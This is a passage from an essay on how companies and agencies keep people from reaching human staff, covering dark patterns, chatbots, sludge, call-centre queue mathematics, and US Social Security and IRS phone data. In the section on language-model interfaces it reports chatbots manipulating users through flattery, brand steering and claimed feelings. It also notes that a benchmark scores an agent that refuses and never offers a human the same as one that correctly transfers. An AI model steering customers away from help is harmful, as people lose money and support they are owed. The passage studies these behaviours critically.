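The experiments by Kagan and colleagues on waiting times and chatbots come closer to the subject, but their participants always reached a resolution. A direct test would give people the same problem and vary only the position of the contact link or the number of failed attempts before a human becomes available. Deployers can run such tests on their own customers, and some probably do when they adjust their menus, but they have little reason to publish the results.

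### Subscriptions and appeals

Regulators have taken obstruction most seriously when customers are trying to cancel something. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. To cancel, customers had to get through several pages of offers and reminders of what they would lose. According to the complaint, Amazon called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled the case in 2025.

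The nickname suggests that people inside the company knew how long the process felt. Such evidence is rare for contact pages and chatbots, where investigators usually have only the interface and the complaints. Cancellation is also easier to judge because it doesn't require a human. A regulator can count the clicks needed to join and to leave, and ask the company to explain the difference. But a company accused of hiding its staff can reply, perhaps truthfully, that staff are scarce and that the chatbot saves them for the people who need them most.

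The commission's 2025 lawsuit against Uber alleged that customers faced a long series of screens when they tried to cancel their Uber One subscription, and that Uber told some of them to contact customer support but gave them no way to do so. If so, those customers could not cancel because they could not reach support, and they kept paying for a service they had tried to leave. Uber denied the allegations and said that its cancellation process was simple.

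In October 2025 the European Commission applied the idea of dark patterns to complaints and appeals. It issued preliminary findings that Meta's Facebook and Instagram had breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It found that reporting illegal content took unnecessary steps, and that the reporting tools seemed to use dark patterns that could confuse and discourage people. It also found that users who appealed against a moderation decision could not explain their case or attach evidence. Meta disputed that it had broken the law and said it had already changed its reporting and appeal tools. Companies can reply to preliminary findings before the Commission decides.

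The objection to the appeal form applies well beyond social media. A contact route can be easy to find and lead to a person, but still give users no way to provide the information that person needs. Suppose a filter removes a doctor's photo of a skin condition as nudity, and the doctor can only press "appeal". The reviewer sees the photo but is not told it was meant for medical students, so even a careful reviewer may repeat the filter's mistake.

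### When the interface is a language model

An auditor can map a menu once because it is the same for everyone, but a language model writes a new reply each time and can adapt it to what the customer has just said. Its replies could keep people from reaching staff without hiding the option, for example through sympathy, assurances that the problem is nearly solved, or mentions of a long wait. Some of these replies may be true and helpful, so it is hard to say when they become a dark pattern.

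People are poor at noticing manipulation in conversation. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had planted five kinds of manipulation in the conversations:

- excessive agreement or flattery
- favouring particular brands
- implying human feelings or experiences
- slipping in changes that the user hadn't asked for
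- harmful or misleading guidance

Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the planted ones. Participants without any protection followed 71.7% of the recommendations that contained a dark pattern.

The other four groups had help from a monitoring program, shown on screen as an animated dog. It either briefed them on dark patterns beforehand or warned them during the conversation, and in two of the groups it also required them to respond. Only the plain warning during the conversation significantly reduced compliance, to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, compliance was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no protection.

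The warning changed people's behavior but did not make them significantly better at spotting manipulation. Participants flagged flattery in only 4.0% of cases and followed the accompanying recommendation 77.0% of the time, the highest compliance rate of the five patterns. They flagged claims to human feelings most often, in 14.0% of cases, but still complied 73.3% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to comply.

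These findings suggest that customers may not realise when a chatbot has talked them out of asking for a human, and so may never complain. With language models, complaints would then be an even poorer guide to the problem than they were with menus. But the experiment was small, with about 30 people in each group, and none of them were trying to reach a human. They were planning a trip, so they had no particular reason to resist a suggestion, unlike a customer who is owed money.

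Labels may not help much either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of the steering. New York's requirement to disclose that a customer is talking to a machine is different because customers who want a person would know to keep looking, though they still would not know when the machine is steering them.

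DarkBench, the benchmark that supplied the experiment's five categories, tests models rather than users. It found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, but its prompts are written to draw out such behaviour, so the figure is not a rate for everyday use. DarkBench also has a sixth category, user retention, in which a model tries to build a sense of friendship with the user. This could plausibly keep a lonely person chatting, but a company that runs a support desk wants the conversation to end and would prefer to avoid a refund or a transfer.

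Transferring customers when appropriate is a separate skill for a service agent, and testing it requires cases where a transfer is right and cases where it isn't. τ-bench, published in 2024 by the customer service AI company Sierra, comes close to such a test. A language model plays a customer with a request, and the model under test plays an agent for a retailer or an airline. The agent has a written policy and tools, including one that transfers the customer to a human. Under the policy, the agent should use that tool only when the request is beyond what it can do itself.

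The original scoring, however, mostly checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. If an agent can change a customer's flight but transfers the customer instead, the booking stays the same and the agent fails. If only a human can handle the request, the agent should transfer the customer and leave the database unchanged. But an agent that refuses and never mentions a human also leaves the database unchanged, so it can get the same score. A developer who tuned a model to this test would penalise needless transfers but give the model no reason to make the necessary ones.

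## Friction: how waiting and repeated steps make people give up

Many customers who need a person can give up before reaching one, even if the company prints its phone number on every page and eventually answers every call. They hear that the wait is 40 minutes, or can't find a document that a form asks for, and put the matter off until it is too late. Some of the best evidence on how many people give up and who they are comes from public benefits programs in the United States, where agencies keep records of who applied and who qualified.

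### Sludge and administrative burden

The economist Richard Thaler called this kind of friction "sludge" in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), an editorial in *Science*. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had earlier popularised the "nudge", a design that helps people make choices they would themselves judge to be better, whereas sludge makes good choices harder. In Quartz's *sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler gave sludge two defining characteristics, "friction and bad intentions". Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, leaves out intentions and defines sludge as "excessive or unjustified frictions" that take people's time or money, or that frustrate or humiliate them. Under either definition, somebody still has to decide how much friction is justified.

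Public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide *administrative burden* into three costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists and how to use it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, interviews and waiting. Psychological costs are the stress and stigma. A customer disputing a charge bears all three when they have to work out that the chatbot can't reverse it, send the receipt again after a transfer, and explain the problem to a third person who sounds doubtful.

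People may leave an option unused because it takes more time or effort than it is worth to them. Sunstein (2018), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, also attributes this to inertia, unrealistic optimism and present bias, the habit of giving too much weight to what happens today. Suppose a customer values an hour at $20 and expects a 45-minute call to have a 60% chance of recovering $35. The call takes $15 worth of time and recovers $21 on average, so it is worth making. But the refund comes later, and if the customer gives anything in the future half the weight of the present, the expected refund feels like $10.50, which is less than the $15 of time the call takes today.

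Today, calling tomorrow still looks like a good idea, because the wait and the refund are both in the future and the customer discounts both by half. Tomorrow the customer makes the same calculation and puts the call off again. Nobody has refused the refund, and the customer sincerely intends to call until the deadline has passed. A transfer that sends the caller back to the start adds to the time and effort required, and also suggests that the chance of success was below 60% all along.

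### Could friction be useful?

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that hassle can help an agency that has no good way to tell who is in need. Suppose people must queue for three hours to get a $50 benefit. An electrician who could earn $30 an hour would give up $90 by queueing, so the electrician stays away. A cleaner who could earn $10 an hour would give up only $30, so the cleaner joins the queue. The agency separates them without checking anyone's income, but it wastes three hours of the cleaner's time. Economists call such a hurdle an *ordeal*.

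The result depends on the hurdle. If applicants had to fill in a complicated form instead of queuing, the electrician might need one hour and the cleaner, who reads little English, six. The costs would then be $30 and $60, and only the electrician would apply. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's framework produces this opposite result if applying is harder for people of lower ability.

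Some field evidence supports the ordeal argument. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia in which making households apply for a welfare programme in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, mostly kept out richer households. They also cite an American experiment that offered people help with applying for food assistance. With help available, recipients were healthier on average and received smaller benefits, so the hassle of applying had probably been keeping out people with less need.

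Sunstein lists other defences of friction, such as protecting privacy and gathering information officials need, but thinks most of them are much weaker in practice than in principle.

A refund depends on whether the claim is valid, not on the customer's income. The same argument is therefore weaker as a defense of a tiresome refund procedure, although some false claims do drop out in the Dukes and Zhu model. If the electrician abandons a valid $35 dispute because her time is valuable, she loses money the company owes her.

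### Closing the offices that helped people apply

The US Social Security Administration runs two programmes that pay benefits to people with disabilities. Its field offices help applicants with long forms and medical records, while separate state offices make the medical decisions. When a field office closes, applicants lose nearby help but face the same rules and decision-makers. The agency closed 118 field offices between 2000 and 2014.

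The Social Security Administration was more likely to close offices that served small populations and had other offices nearby, so Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the closures.

After the closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16%. Both declines lasted at least two years. A typical postcode area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer recipients per quarter. If these figures are taken at face value, about four in five of the people who gave up would have qualified, compared with roughly 55% of applicants in the comparison areas.

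If an ordeal works as intended, the people who persist should have stronger claims, and the agency should approve a larger share of those claims. Here the approval rate fell by about 6%, since (1 − 0.155)/(1 − 0.100) ≈ 0.94. A company that says its queue filters out weak complaints could check its own records to see whether staff uphold a larger share of complaints when the queue is longer.

The closures had very different effects on people with different conditions:

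| Severity | How the agency treats such claims | Fall in applications |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Rejects them | 5% |
| Medium | Rejects them at first, approves them on appeal | 34% |
| High | Approves them at once, thinks recovery possible | 17% |
| Very high | Approves them at once, expects no recovery | 3% |

The falls in the top and bottom rows are too small to distinguish clearly from zero. People whose claims were valid, but not obviously so from the file, gave up most often, and theirs are probably the claims where help from a person matters most.

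Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices, 42% to other difficulties of switching offices, such as finding the new one, and only 4% to the longer drive. The average walk-in wait rose by only 4.8 minutes, but they treat this as a sign of wider congestion that would also have affected phone service and the quality of help. Congestion rose even though the agency moved staff from the closed offices to nearby ones. The transferred staff may have needed time to learn different procedures and build relationships with local doctors and schools.

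Deshpande and Li assume that a closure added 15 hours to the work of applying. On that assumption, people gave up benefits as if their time were worth about $100 an hour, which few of them could have earned. Present bias could explain this, or the closure may have led people to expect that the agency would be difficult to deal with from then on.

By the government's standard of who deserves benefits, the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only people with very severe conditions deserve benefits, the closures cost 0.4 times what they saved and were worthwhile. Defending them as a useful ordeal therefore requires believing that the government's standard is far too generous.

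### An interview at a time that suits the applicant

SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, requires applicants to interview with a caseworker, usually by phone. In Los Angeles County, the office chose the time without asking the applicant and sent it by post. A caseworker then called up to three times. Applicants who missed the calls had to reschedule through a call centre, and the county denied their application if they did not complete an interview within 30 days.

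Many applicants for SNAP food benefits never had an interview, even though the county didn't hide it. *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 33.7% of applications in 2018–19 failed because of a missed interview and only 6.5% because the applicant was ineligible.

Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested an easier way to do the interview with 64,798 online applications between October 2020 and May 2021. They randomly chose three-quarters of the applicants to get a text or email with a phone number they could call during opening hours to be interviewed straight away. The others got the usual message telling them to expect a call. Everyone still had to do the interview and kept their scheduled appointment as a backup.

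Just over half of the people who received the number called it, and the average wait on the line was 2.5 minutes. The results were:

- Approvals within five days doubled, from 14% to 28%.
- Approvals within 30 days rose by 6.2 percentage points, from 48.9%.
- The share who had received benefits at any point within five months rose by 2.2 points.

For every 1,000 applicants who got the number, about 62 more had food assistance within a month. About 40 of those would have got it later anyway, by reapplying or sorting out the problem, and about 22 would have received none during the five months. The figure of 22 is probably too low, because people in the comparison group who reapplied had a 75% chance of receiving the number the second time. Each extra month on the programme was worth about $450 to a household.

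The county may have produced this gain by taking caseworkers away from scheduled interviews. Giannella and colleagues found no significant harm to the comparison group, but their estimate can't rule out a drop of nearly four percentage points in its approval rate. When California's unemployment benefits website linked to the application site, calls rose three- to fourfold and waits lengthened, but the phone line still helped applicants about as much as before.

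In a 2022 draft, Giannella and colleagues reported a gain in long-term enrolment of about 3.8 points among applicants who qualified for emergency benefits and 1.7 among the rest. Almost all of the gain was among people who appeared eligible. Both results count against the ordeal argument, since the old procedure had been turning away people with strong claims. The emergency cases may have gained more partly because the county gave them earlier appointments, which are easier to miss. The experiment took place during the pandemic and added a second route to the interview, so it can't show what would happen if a county dropped scheduled interviews altogether.

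Other work suggests that Los Angeles was not unusual. Moynihan, in *Making SNAP Interviews More Flexible Increases Take-up*, describes a similar trial in Boulder, Colorado, where again about half the people offered a flexible interview took it up. Homonoff and Somerville, in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied people already on SNAP, who must periodically prove that they still qualify. Those with a later interview date had less time to reschedule if they missed it, and were over 20% less likely to keep their benefits. People who lost benefits because of a later date missed out on an average of $600 over the following year.

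Missing out on a benefit can also lead to other financial problems. *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access* (Homonoff, Lee and Meckel, 2025) linked the Los Angeles experiment and a similar one in San Francisco to people's credit reports. People who missed out on SNAP for procedural reasons ended up with more debt, more missed payments and lower credit scores.

### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

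In 2006 Indiana hired IBM to run much of its welfare system under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract. Until then, each family had a local caseworker who knew its case and helped with the paperwork. IBM replaced the caseworkers with a website and call centres. Its software put tasks in a queue, and callers spoke to a different operator each time.

The call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the resulting notice didn't identify the mistake. By early 2009, the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents. According to Indiana's later lawsuit, one woman lost her benefits after missing an interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she called to explain.

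The IBM system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, in three waves from October 2007 to May 2008, before the state halted the expansion. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared those counties with the ones that kept their caseworkers, leaving out the two most populous. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years. A year after the change, enrolment in the IBM counties was 15% lower for SNAP, 24% lower for TANF (cash assistance for families with children) and 4% lower for Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes).

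The difference between programmes comes largely from how often people had to prove again that they qualified. TANF recipients did so every six months and had to report every change in income in between, while Medicaid recipients usually did so once a year. TANF recipients may also have been worse off to begin with and so less able to cope. To check this, Wu and Meyer looked at people who were receiving all three benefits when the rollout began and who dealt with the same call centres. Over three years, their enrolment fell most in TANF, which required them to repeat the procedure most often. It fell by 11.5%, compared with 4.2% for SNAP, and barely changed for Medicaid.

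Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and brought back face-to-face help. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the former IBM counties was still about 2% lower than elsewhere. The Medicaid estimates are less certain than the others. Even the short-run estimate is not statistically significant under a stricter method of calculating the margin of error.

The evidence from Indiana only partly supports the ordeal argument. New SNAP recipients in the IBM counties had incomes 8.9% lower than new recipients would otherwise have had, so the hassle had put off better-off applicants. But the people who left SNAP were also poorer, by 7.9%, and their disability rate was 5.1% higher. Wu and Meyer attribute this to friction driving out both the least and the most needy. People with little need are mostly found among new applicants, while people with great need make up more of those who have to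 renew. On average, the remaining SNAP recipients were slightly needier than before, so an official who looked only at the average would have concluded that the new system was working. Overpayments also fell sharply across Indiana, and some of the people who never enrolled were probably ineligible.

People trying to reach a human through an escalation path are usually more like the people renewing than like new applicants, because they already have the account, claim or benefit and something has gone wrong with it. If the Indiana pattern holds for them, friction will drive away many of those who need help most. Friction may do less harm as a check on new applicants, though the field office closures show that it can also turn away people with valid claims.

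### Who gives up

The clearest differences are by education and income. After a field office closed, applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school, 7% among high school graduates and 5% among college graduates. They fell by 11% among people who had earned less than $5,000 a year and 4% among those who had earned more than $25,000. Younger people gave up more often than people over 50. In Indiana, SNAP enrolment fell further in poorer counties, and the people who left SNAP were 3.5% more likely to be non-white.

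Applications fell by about 12% among people with mental health conditions, twice the fall among people with back pain and similar problems. One reason may be that depression or anxiety makes it harder to call back a third time, but Deshpande and Li didn't test this. The Indiana lawsuit describes a deaf applicant who waited a long time for her benefits because she had to do a telephone interview. Her case shows how requiring a single channel can shut somebody out, but not how often that happens.

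The effect of language is less clear. After a closure, applications fell by about 11% among people who didn't speak English and 6% among English speakers, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differed. A phone menu in a second language probably makes a difference, and the CFPB's complaints about chatbots suggest that it does, but neither source measures the size of the gap.

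The evidence on people who are short of time is mixed. In Los Angeles, the county denied working households for missed interviews much more often than unemployed ones, and some rejected applicants said the appointments clashed with work or family. But in the 2022 draft, applicants with jobs did not gain significantly more from the flexible phone line than those without. Perhaps unemployed applicants found it just as hard to keep an assigned appointment.

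People with poor phone or internet connections are largely missing from the Los Angeles data. The experiment excluded the roughly 2% of applicants who gave neither a phone number nor an email address, and it covered only people who had managed to apply online. A dropped call that sends someone to the back of the queue must be harder on a person with a weak signal or few prepaid minutes, but these studies didn't measure how much harder.

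### From call centres to chatbots

None of these programmes used a language model. Even in Indiana, people who got through on the phone usually spoke to a human, though one who didn't know their case and often couldn't explain what was wrong with it. Enrolment fell because of several changes, including lost documents and a lower tolerance for mistakes, and Wu and Meyer can't separate the effect of losing the caseworker from the rest. Indiana's 15% loss of SNAP recipients therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the share of valid claims a bank would lose by replacing its phone staff with a chatbot.

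A good chatbot could remove some of this friction. It can answer at three in the morning, in Spanish, and tell an applicant which payslip is missing, a detail Indiana's notices left out. The Los Angeles phone line helped partly because people could call when it suited them and hardly had to wait, and a chatbot can offer the same. But callers in Los Angeles also reached somebody who could complete the interview. If a chatbot answers at once but then puts people in a queue for someone who can do that, they still have to wait, just later in the process.

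It is also unclear whether customers would give up more easily than benefit applicants. A $35 refund is much less than $450 a month in food assistance, so more people might give up on it. But a refund usually takes less paperwork, and many bank customers have more money and education than the people who gave up after the office closures.

The chatbot experiments by Kagan and colleagues can't settle this, but a deployer could by copying the Los Angeles design. It would give a random share of its chatbot users a direct phone number for staff, then check months later how many in each group had recovered what they were owed. If it introduces its chatbot in some regions before others, it could also make the comparison that Wu and Meyer made in Indiana. Either way, it would have to count the customers who stopped writing.

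## Understaffing: how a small shortage closes the path

Once a customer has found the option of human help and decided to wait, the outcome depends on how many employees are free. As staffing falls, waits stay short over a wide range and then rise very steeply, so cutting a tenth of the staff can lengthen waits by far more than a tenth. A phone line that copes comfortably may fall permanently behind if it loses only three or four people.

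### Load and the Erlang C formula

The *load* on a phone line is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the average time an employee spends on each. If 100 people call every hour and each call takes 6 minutes, 600 minutes, or 10 hours, of work arrive every hour. This is a load of 10, enough to keep ten employees busy without a pause.

Ten employees are still too few because calls arrive at random. When calls are slow, some of them have nothing to do, and they can't save that time for the next rush. The team never makes up the lost time, so the queue has no stable length.

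In 1917 the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula that call centres still use to decide how many people they need. Erlang C gives the probability P that a caller has to wait:

P = X / (X + Y)

X = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

Y = 1 + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

A is the load, N is the number of employees, and N! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N. Y adds up the situations in which at least one employee is free, and X those in which all of them are busy. If T is the average handling time, the average wait W, with callers who get through at once counted as zero, is:

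W = P × T / (N − A)

With 14 employees and a load of 10, X is about 4,015 and Y about 19,041, so P is 0.174. The average wait is 0.174 × 6 / 4 = 0.26 minutes, or 16 seconds. The same calculation for smaller teams gives:

| Employees | Share of time they are busy | Callers who have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 16 seconds |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 34 seconds |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 81 seconds |
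| 11 | 91% | 68% | 4 minutes 6 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | no stable value | no stable value |

The average wait depends mainly on the spare capacity, N − A. Going from 14 employees to 11 cuts the staff by about a fifth but the spare capacity by three quarters, which makes the average wait almost 16 times as long. The drop from 12 to 11 alone triples the wait.

The table also shows why deployers are tempted to cut staff. Fourteen employees spend 29% of their time waiting for calls, which looks like waste. Splitting the 14 into two specialised groups of seven, each taking half the calls, also raises the average wait from 16 seconds to 58, because one group can be idle while callers queue for the other.

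Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution), that any employee can take any call in order of arrival, and that nobody hangs up. Real phone lines break all of these assumptions to some degree. Waits are longer than the formula predicts when calls bunch together at busy times, and shorter when callers give up.

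### The automation trap

Suppose the deployer of this phone line adds a chatbot that handles the 40 easiest of the 100 calls each hour. These are password resets and questions about opening hours, which used to take an employee 1.5 minutes each. The bot removes 40% of the calls but only 10% of the work, or 60 of the 600 minutes. The other 60 calls average 9 minutes each. Together they take 540 minutes of work each hour, so the load is 9.

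A manager who sees the bot handling 40% of contacts may conclude that the team can shrink by 40%, from 14 people to 8. But 9 hours of work arrive each hour, and eight people can do at most 8. If nobody hung up, the queue would grow by nearly 7 callers an hour. After an eight-hour day, about 53 people would be waiting, and the last of them would wait another hour to reach someone.

The bot justifies removing about one employee. The average wait would be 21 seconds with 13 staff and 48 seconds with 12.

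The result depends on which calls the bot takes. If it took a random 40%, the load would fall to 6, and eight employees could handle it with an average wait of about a minute. That is still four times the original wait, because a small team needs proportionally more spare capacity than a large one. But bots tend to do best on short, standard questions, so the real case is probably closer to the first example.

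The same check can be applied to the job cuts that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed. The bank credited its bot with removing 2,000 calls a week. The 45 people in those roles, working 38 hours each, would supply about 1,700 hours a week, so each removed call would have had to save about 50 minutes of paid time to justify the cut. Unless something else was also freeing up staff, the cut was far too large for the saving.

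### Why the queue never becomes endless

Real queues don't grow for ever, because people hang up. This abandonment also makes the shortage hard to see.

Erlang A, a common extension of the formula, accounts for callers who hang up when they run out of patience. Suppose callers would wait 10 minutes on average before hanging up, with wide variation. For the team of eight facing a load of 9, about 19% of callers would then give up, and the average time in the queue would be just under 2 minutes. That average would look acceptable in an annual report, even though under Erlang C, which assumes nobody hangs up, the team's queue would grow without limit.

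If callers were more patient, fewer would leave. But eight employees can do only eight ninths of the work, so at least 11% of callers must leave without help, however long they are willing to wait. Some of them will call again, which further overloads the line.

Of every 100 customers in this example, the bot handles 40, employees answer 49 and 11 hang up. The deployer could truthfully announce that it served 89% of customers with an average wait of 2 minutes. The reach rate, ignoring any time limit, is 81%, or lower if some of the bot's 40 had asked for a person. Since a deployer may profit from containment, it has little reason to publish the reach rate. Three public agencies publish, or have had to disclose, enough data to make a similar comparison for real callers.

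### The US Social Security Administration

An AI agent answers 74 frequently asked questions on the US Social Security Administration's (SSA) national phone number. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the agency might reclaim. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that the bot ignored his key presses and kept giving canned answers to other questions, and that he reached an employee only after it seemed to glitch. The agency did not answer KFF's questions.

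The SSA Office of the Inspector General audited the agency's phone line at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Its report, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), covers about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 37% of the calls and employees handled 35%. Callers abandoned 25%, as the agency defines abandonment, and 3% reached a message that all queues were full. Employees answered roughly 58% of the calls from people trying to reach one, not counting calls that automation handled or that ended in the phone menu.

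The agency's main published measure, the *average speed of answer*, was 15.9 minutes that year, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The figure is low mostly because of callbacks. When the expected wait is longer than 5 minutes, callers can hang up and have the agency call them back. The agency counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes.

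Most people who reached an employee did so through a callback. Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold for an average of 59 minutes, and returned 23.8 million calls after an average of 108.6 minutes. The average wait across both groups was about 95 minutes, but it falls to about 17 minutes, close to the published figure, if waits for callbacks are counted as zero.

Waiting an hour for a callback is much less unpleasant than listening to an hour of hold music, so the 95-minute wait is less of a hardship than it sounds. It is still a hardship, because the agency doesn't tell people how long the callback will take, and they have to be able to answer when it comes. If they miss three attempts, the agency records an abandoned call.

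The Social Security Administration (SSA) also counts a call as abandoned when its own staff never call back. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency cancels all unreturned callbacks at the end of each day. These callers may have waited all afternoon, but the agency counts them with those who hung up. It excludes all abandoned calls from its wait times.

In June 2025 the average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes. According to agency data reported by Nextgov, callers who stayed on hold that month waited 64.5 minutes on average, almost five times the headline figure. Nextgov also reported that Warren's staff, who made test calls at around that time, waited an hour and 45 minutes, with many calls dropped. The staff's sample may have been small or badly timed.

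In March 2025 the agency's website showed the average queue time and the average wait for a callback, among other measures. By July it had removed everything except the average speed of answer, the number and percentage of automated calls, the total number of customers served, and the share of calls answered within given times. Star Tribune's *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics* noted that the withheld data included a live count of people on hold. The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that the wait times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling, KFF Health News reported. Some people might indeed not have called, but others could have used the data to call at a less busy time.

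The audit concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. The agency made both points in its reply, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Both can be true and the headline figure can still mislead, because the auditors tested whether the agency had calculated its measure correctly. An earlier draft of the audit gave a "total wait time" averaging between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted in a blog post, *You Can’t Trust Social Security’s IG* (2026). According to the document's revision history, the figure disappeared after the agency had reviewed the draft.

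The total number of customers served has a different weakness, since it combines people who spoke to an employee with those who only used the automated system. The Social Security Administration served 65% more callers in the audited year than in the year before. Automation accounted for most of the growth, at least between October and April, when the agency's table shows that the number served by employees rose by 7% while the number served by automation more than tripled. For part of the audited year, the agency also counted each automated response as a separate call, so the increase may be partly an error.

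It is hard to tell how many of the automated calls ended well, because only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the agency's survey. Of those who responded, 87% said their problem was resolved on the first contact. McGing would have been able to take the survey because of the glitch. If he had given up on the bot, he would have had to find a feedback form on the website.

The audit also contains a real example of how much extra staff can help. In July 2025 the agency began moving about 1,000 field office employees to the national number each day, which raised the number of people available by 24%, from about 4,050 to 5,030. The average speed of answer fell by 44% in a month, from 13.3 minutes to 7.5, even though the line served 9% more callers. Waits on hold and for callbacks also fell.

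Those employees had stopped doing other work, and the auditors did not examine the effect on field offices. The agency told the auditors it had found no major problems. But its table shows that between October 2025 and April 2026, field office staff answered 20% fewer calls than in the same months two years earlier, while employees on the national number served 40% more callers. The combined increase was about 12%.

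In *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the agency reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the year, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, and said that no caller had gotten a busy signal in the last six months. In August, the Social Security Administration (2026) had announced an average of 0.6 minutes for July.

Some of this improvement is certainly real. Employees served 47% of calls to the national number between October and April, up from 34% two years before, when call volume was almost the same. About a quarter of calls still ended without an employee or the automated system serving the caller. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, who used to work at the agency, told The Daily Upside in *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026) that gains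 this large are hard to believe after such large staff cuts.

The average speed of answer can't settle that argument because, as AARP points out, the figure for June 2026 still leaves out the wait for a callback. An average below a minute could mean that almost everyone gets through at once, or that most of those who don't are choosing a callback. The agency no longer publishes how long callbacks take.

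### The US tax agency

In the 2026 filing season, employees of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) answered only 9.9 million of the 48.1 million calls the agency received, or 21%. *Level of Service*, the measure the IRS has used for years to judge its phone service, reached 73% that season, which could be misread as the share of callers who got through. Both figures appear in *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026), published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation inside the IRS that helps taxpayers and reports on the agency's failings.

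Level of Service covers only the IRS's main account lines. It excludes calls that the system routes to an automated response and calls from people who hang up before joining a queue. Employees answered 59% of calls on the main lines alone, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (2026). The rest of the gap comes from calls that never reached those lines.

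The 21% isn't a reach rate either. It counts every caller who wanted a recorded answer and got one as somebody no employee helped. The ten busiest lines, which took about a third of all calls, give a fairer picture. Employees answered about 48% of calls to them, but the share varied greatly from one line to another:

| Line | Calls answered by an employee | Average time on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law questions | 78% | 4 minutes |
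| Tax professionals | 72% | 8 minutes |
| Individual income tax | 67% | 8 minutes |
| Identity theft | 41% | 9 minutes |
| Payment plans and unpaid balances | 31% | 45 minutes |
| Returns frozen over suspected identity theft | 19% | 20 minutes |

The line for frozen returns is an escalation path in the strict sense. Automated filters suspended more than 14 million returns during the season, and if the IRS suspected identity theft, taxpayers had to prove who they were before it would release their refunds. Only about one in five calls to the line for proving identity reached an employee. The agency's headline figure, Level of Service, excludes this line, so it would have been the same if every one of those calls had gone unanswered.

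The hold times are a poor guide to the chance of getting through. Callers with an identity theft problem waited 9 minutes on average, about as long as tax professionals, but far fewer of their calls reached anyone. Callers asking about frozen returns waited less than half as long as those asking about payment plans, but were less likely to get an answer.

Both the IRS's Level of Service and the share of all calls answered by employees fell between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the IRS reported a Level of Service of 87% with a wait of 3 minutes on its main lines, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* (2025). Employees answered 25% of all calls that season. Level of Service does fall when phone service gets worse, but callers can learn very little from the figure itself about their chances of reaching an employee.

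Part of the fall was deliberate, and the Taxpayer Advocate had asked for it. The employees on the main lines also process letters and paper cases, and they can't switch easily between the two. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) reported in January that, to meet a high target, the IRS had put so many of them on the phones that they spent as much as 34% of their time waiting for a call. In the 2023 season they waited nearly 1.3 million hours in total, while paper cases piled up. Some of that idle time was needed to keep waits short, since even the team of 14 in the worked example was idle 29% of the time. But National Taxpayers Union's *Grading the IRS* notes that employees sat idle on the main line, where answered calls count towards the headline figure, while specialised lines went unanswered. The IRS therefore had an incentive to keep spare staff on the main line when other lines needed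 them.

The Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, has recommended that the IRS replace Level of Service as a benchmark with several measures closer to what callers experience. The IRS lowered its target for the main lines, which let employees clear more correspondence, and according to the National Taxpayers Union it is now introducing alternative measures. Collins also credited the agency with a filing season that went better than she had expected. Most people filed electronically and never needed to call, so mainly those with an unusual problem found out how hard it was to reach anyone.

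### The UK tax authority

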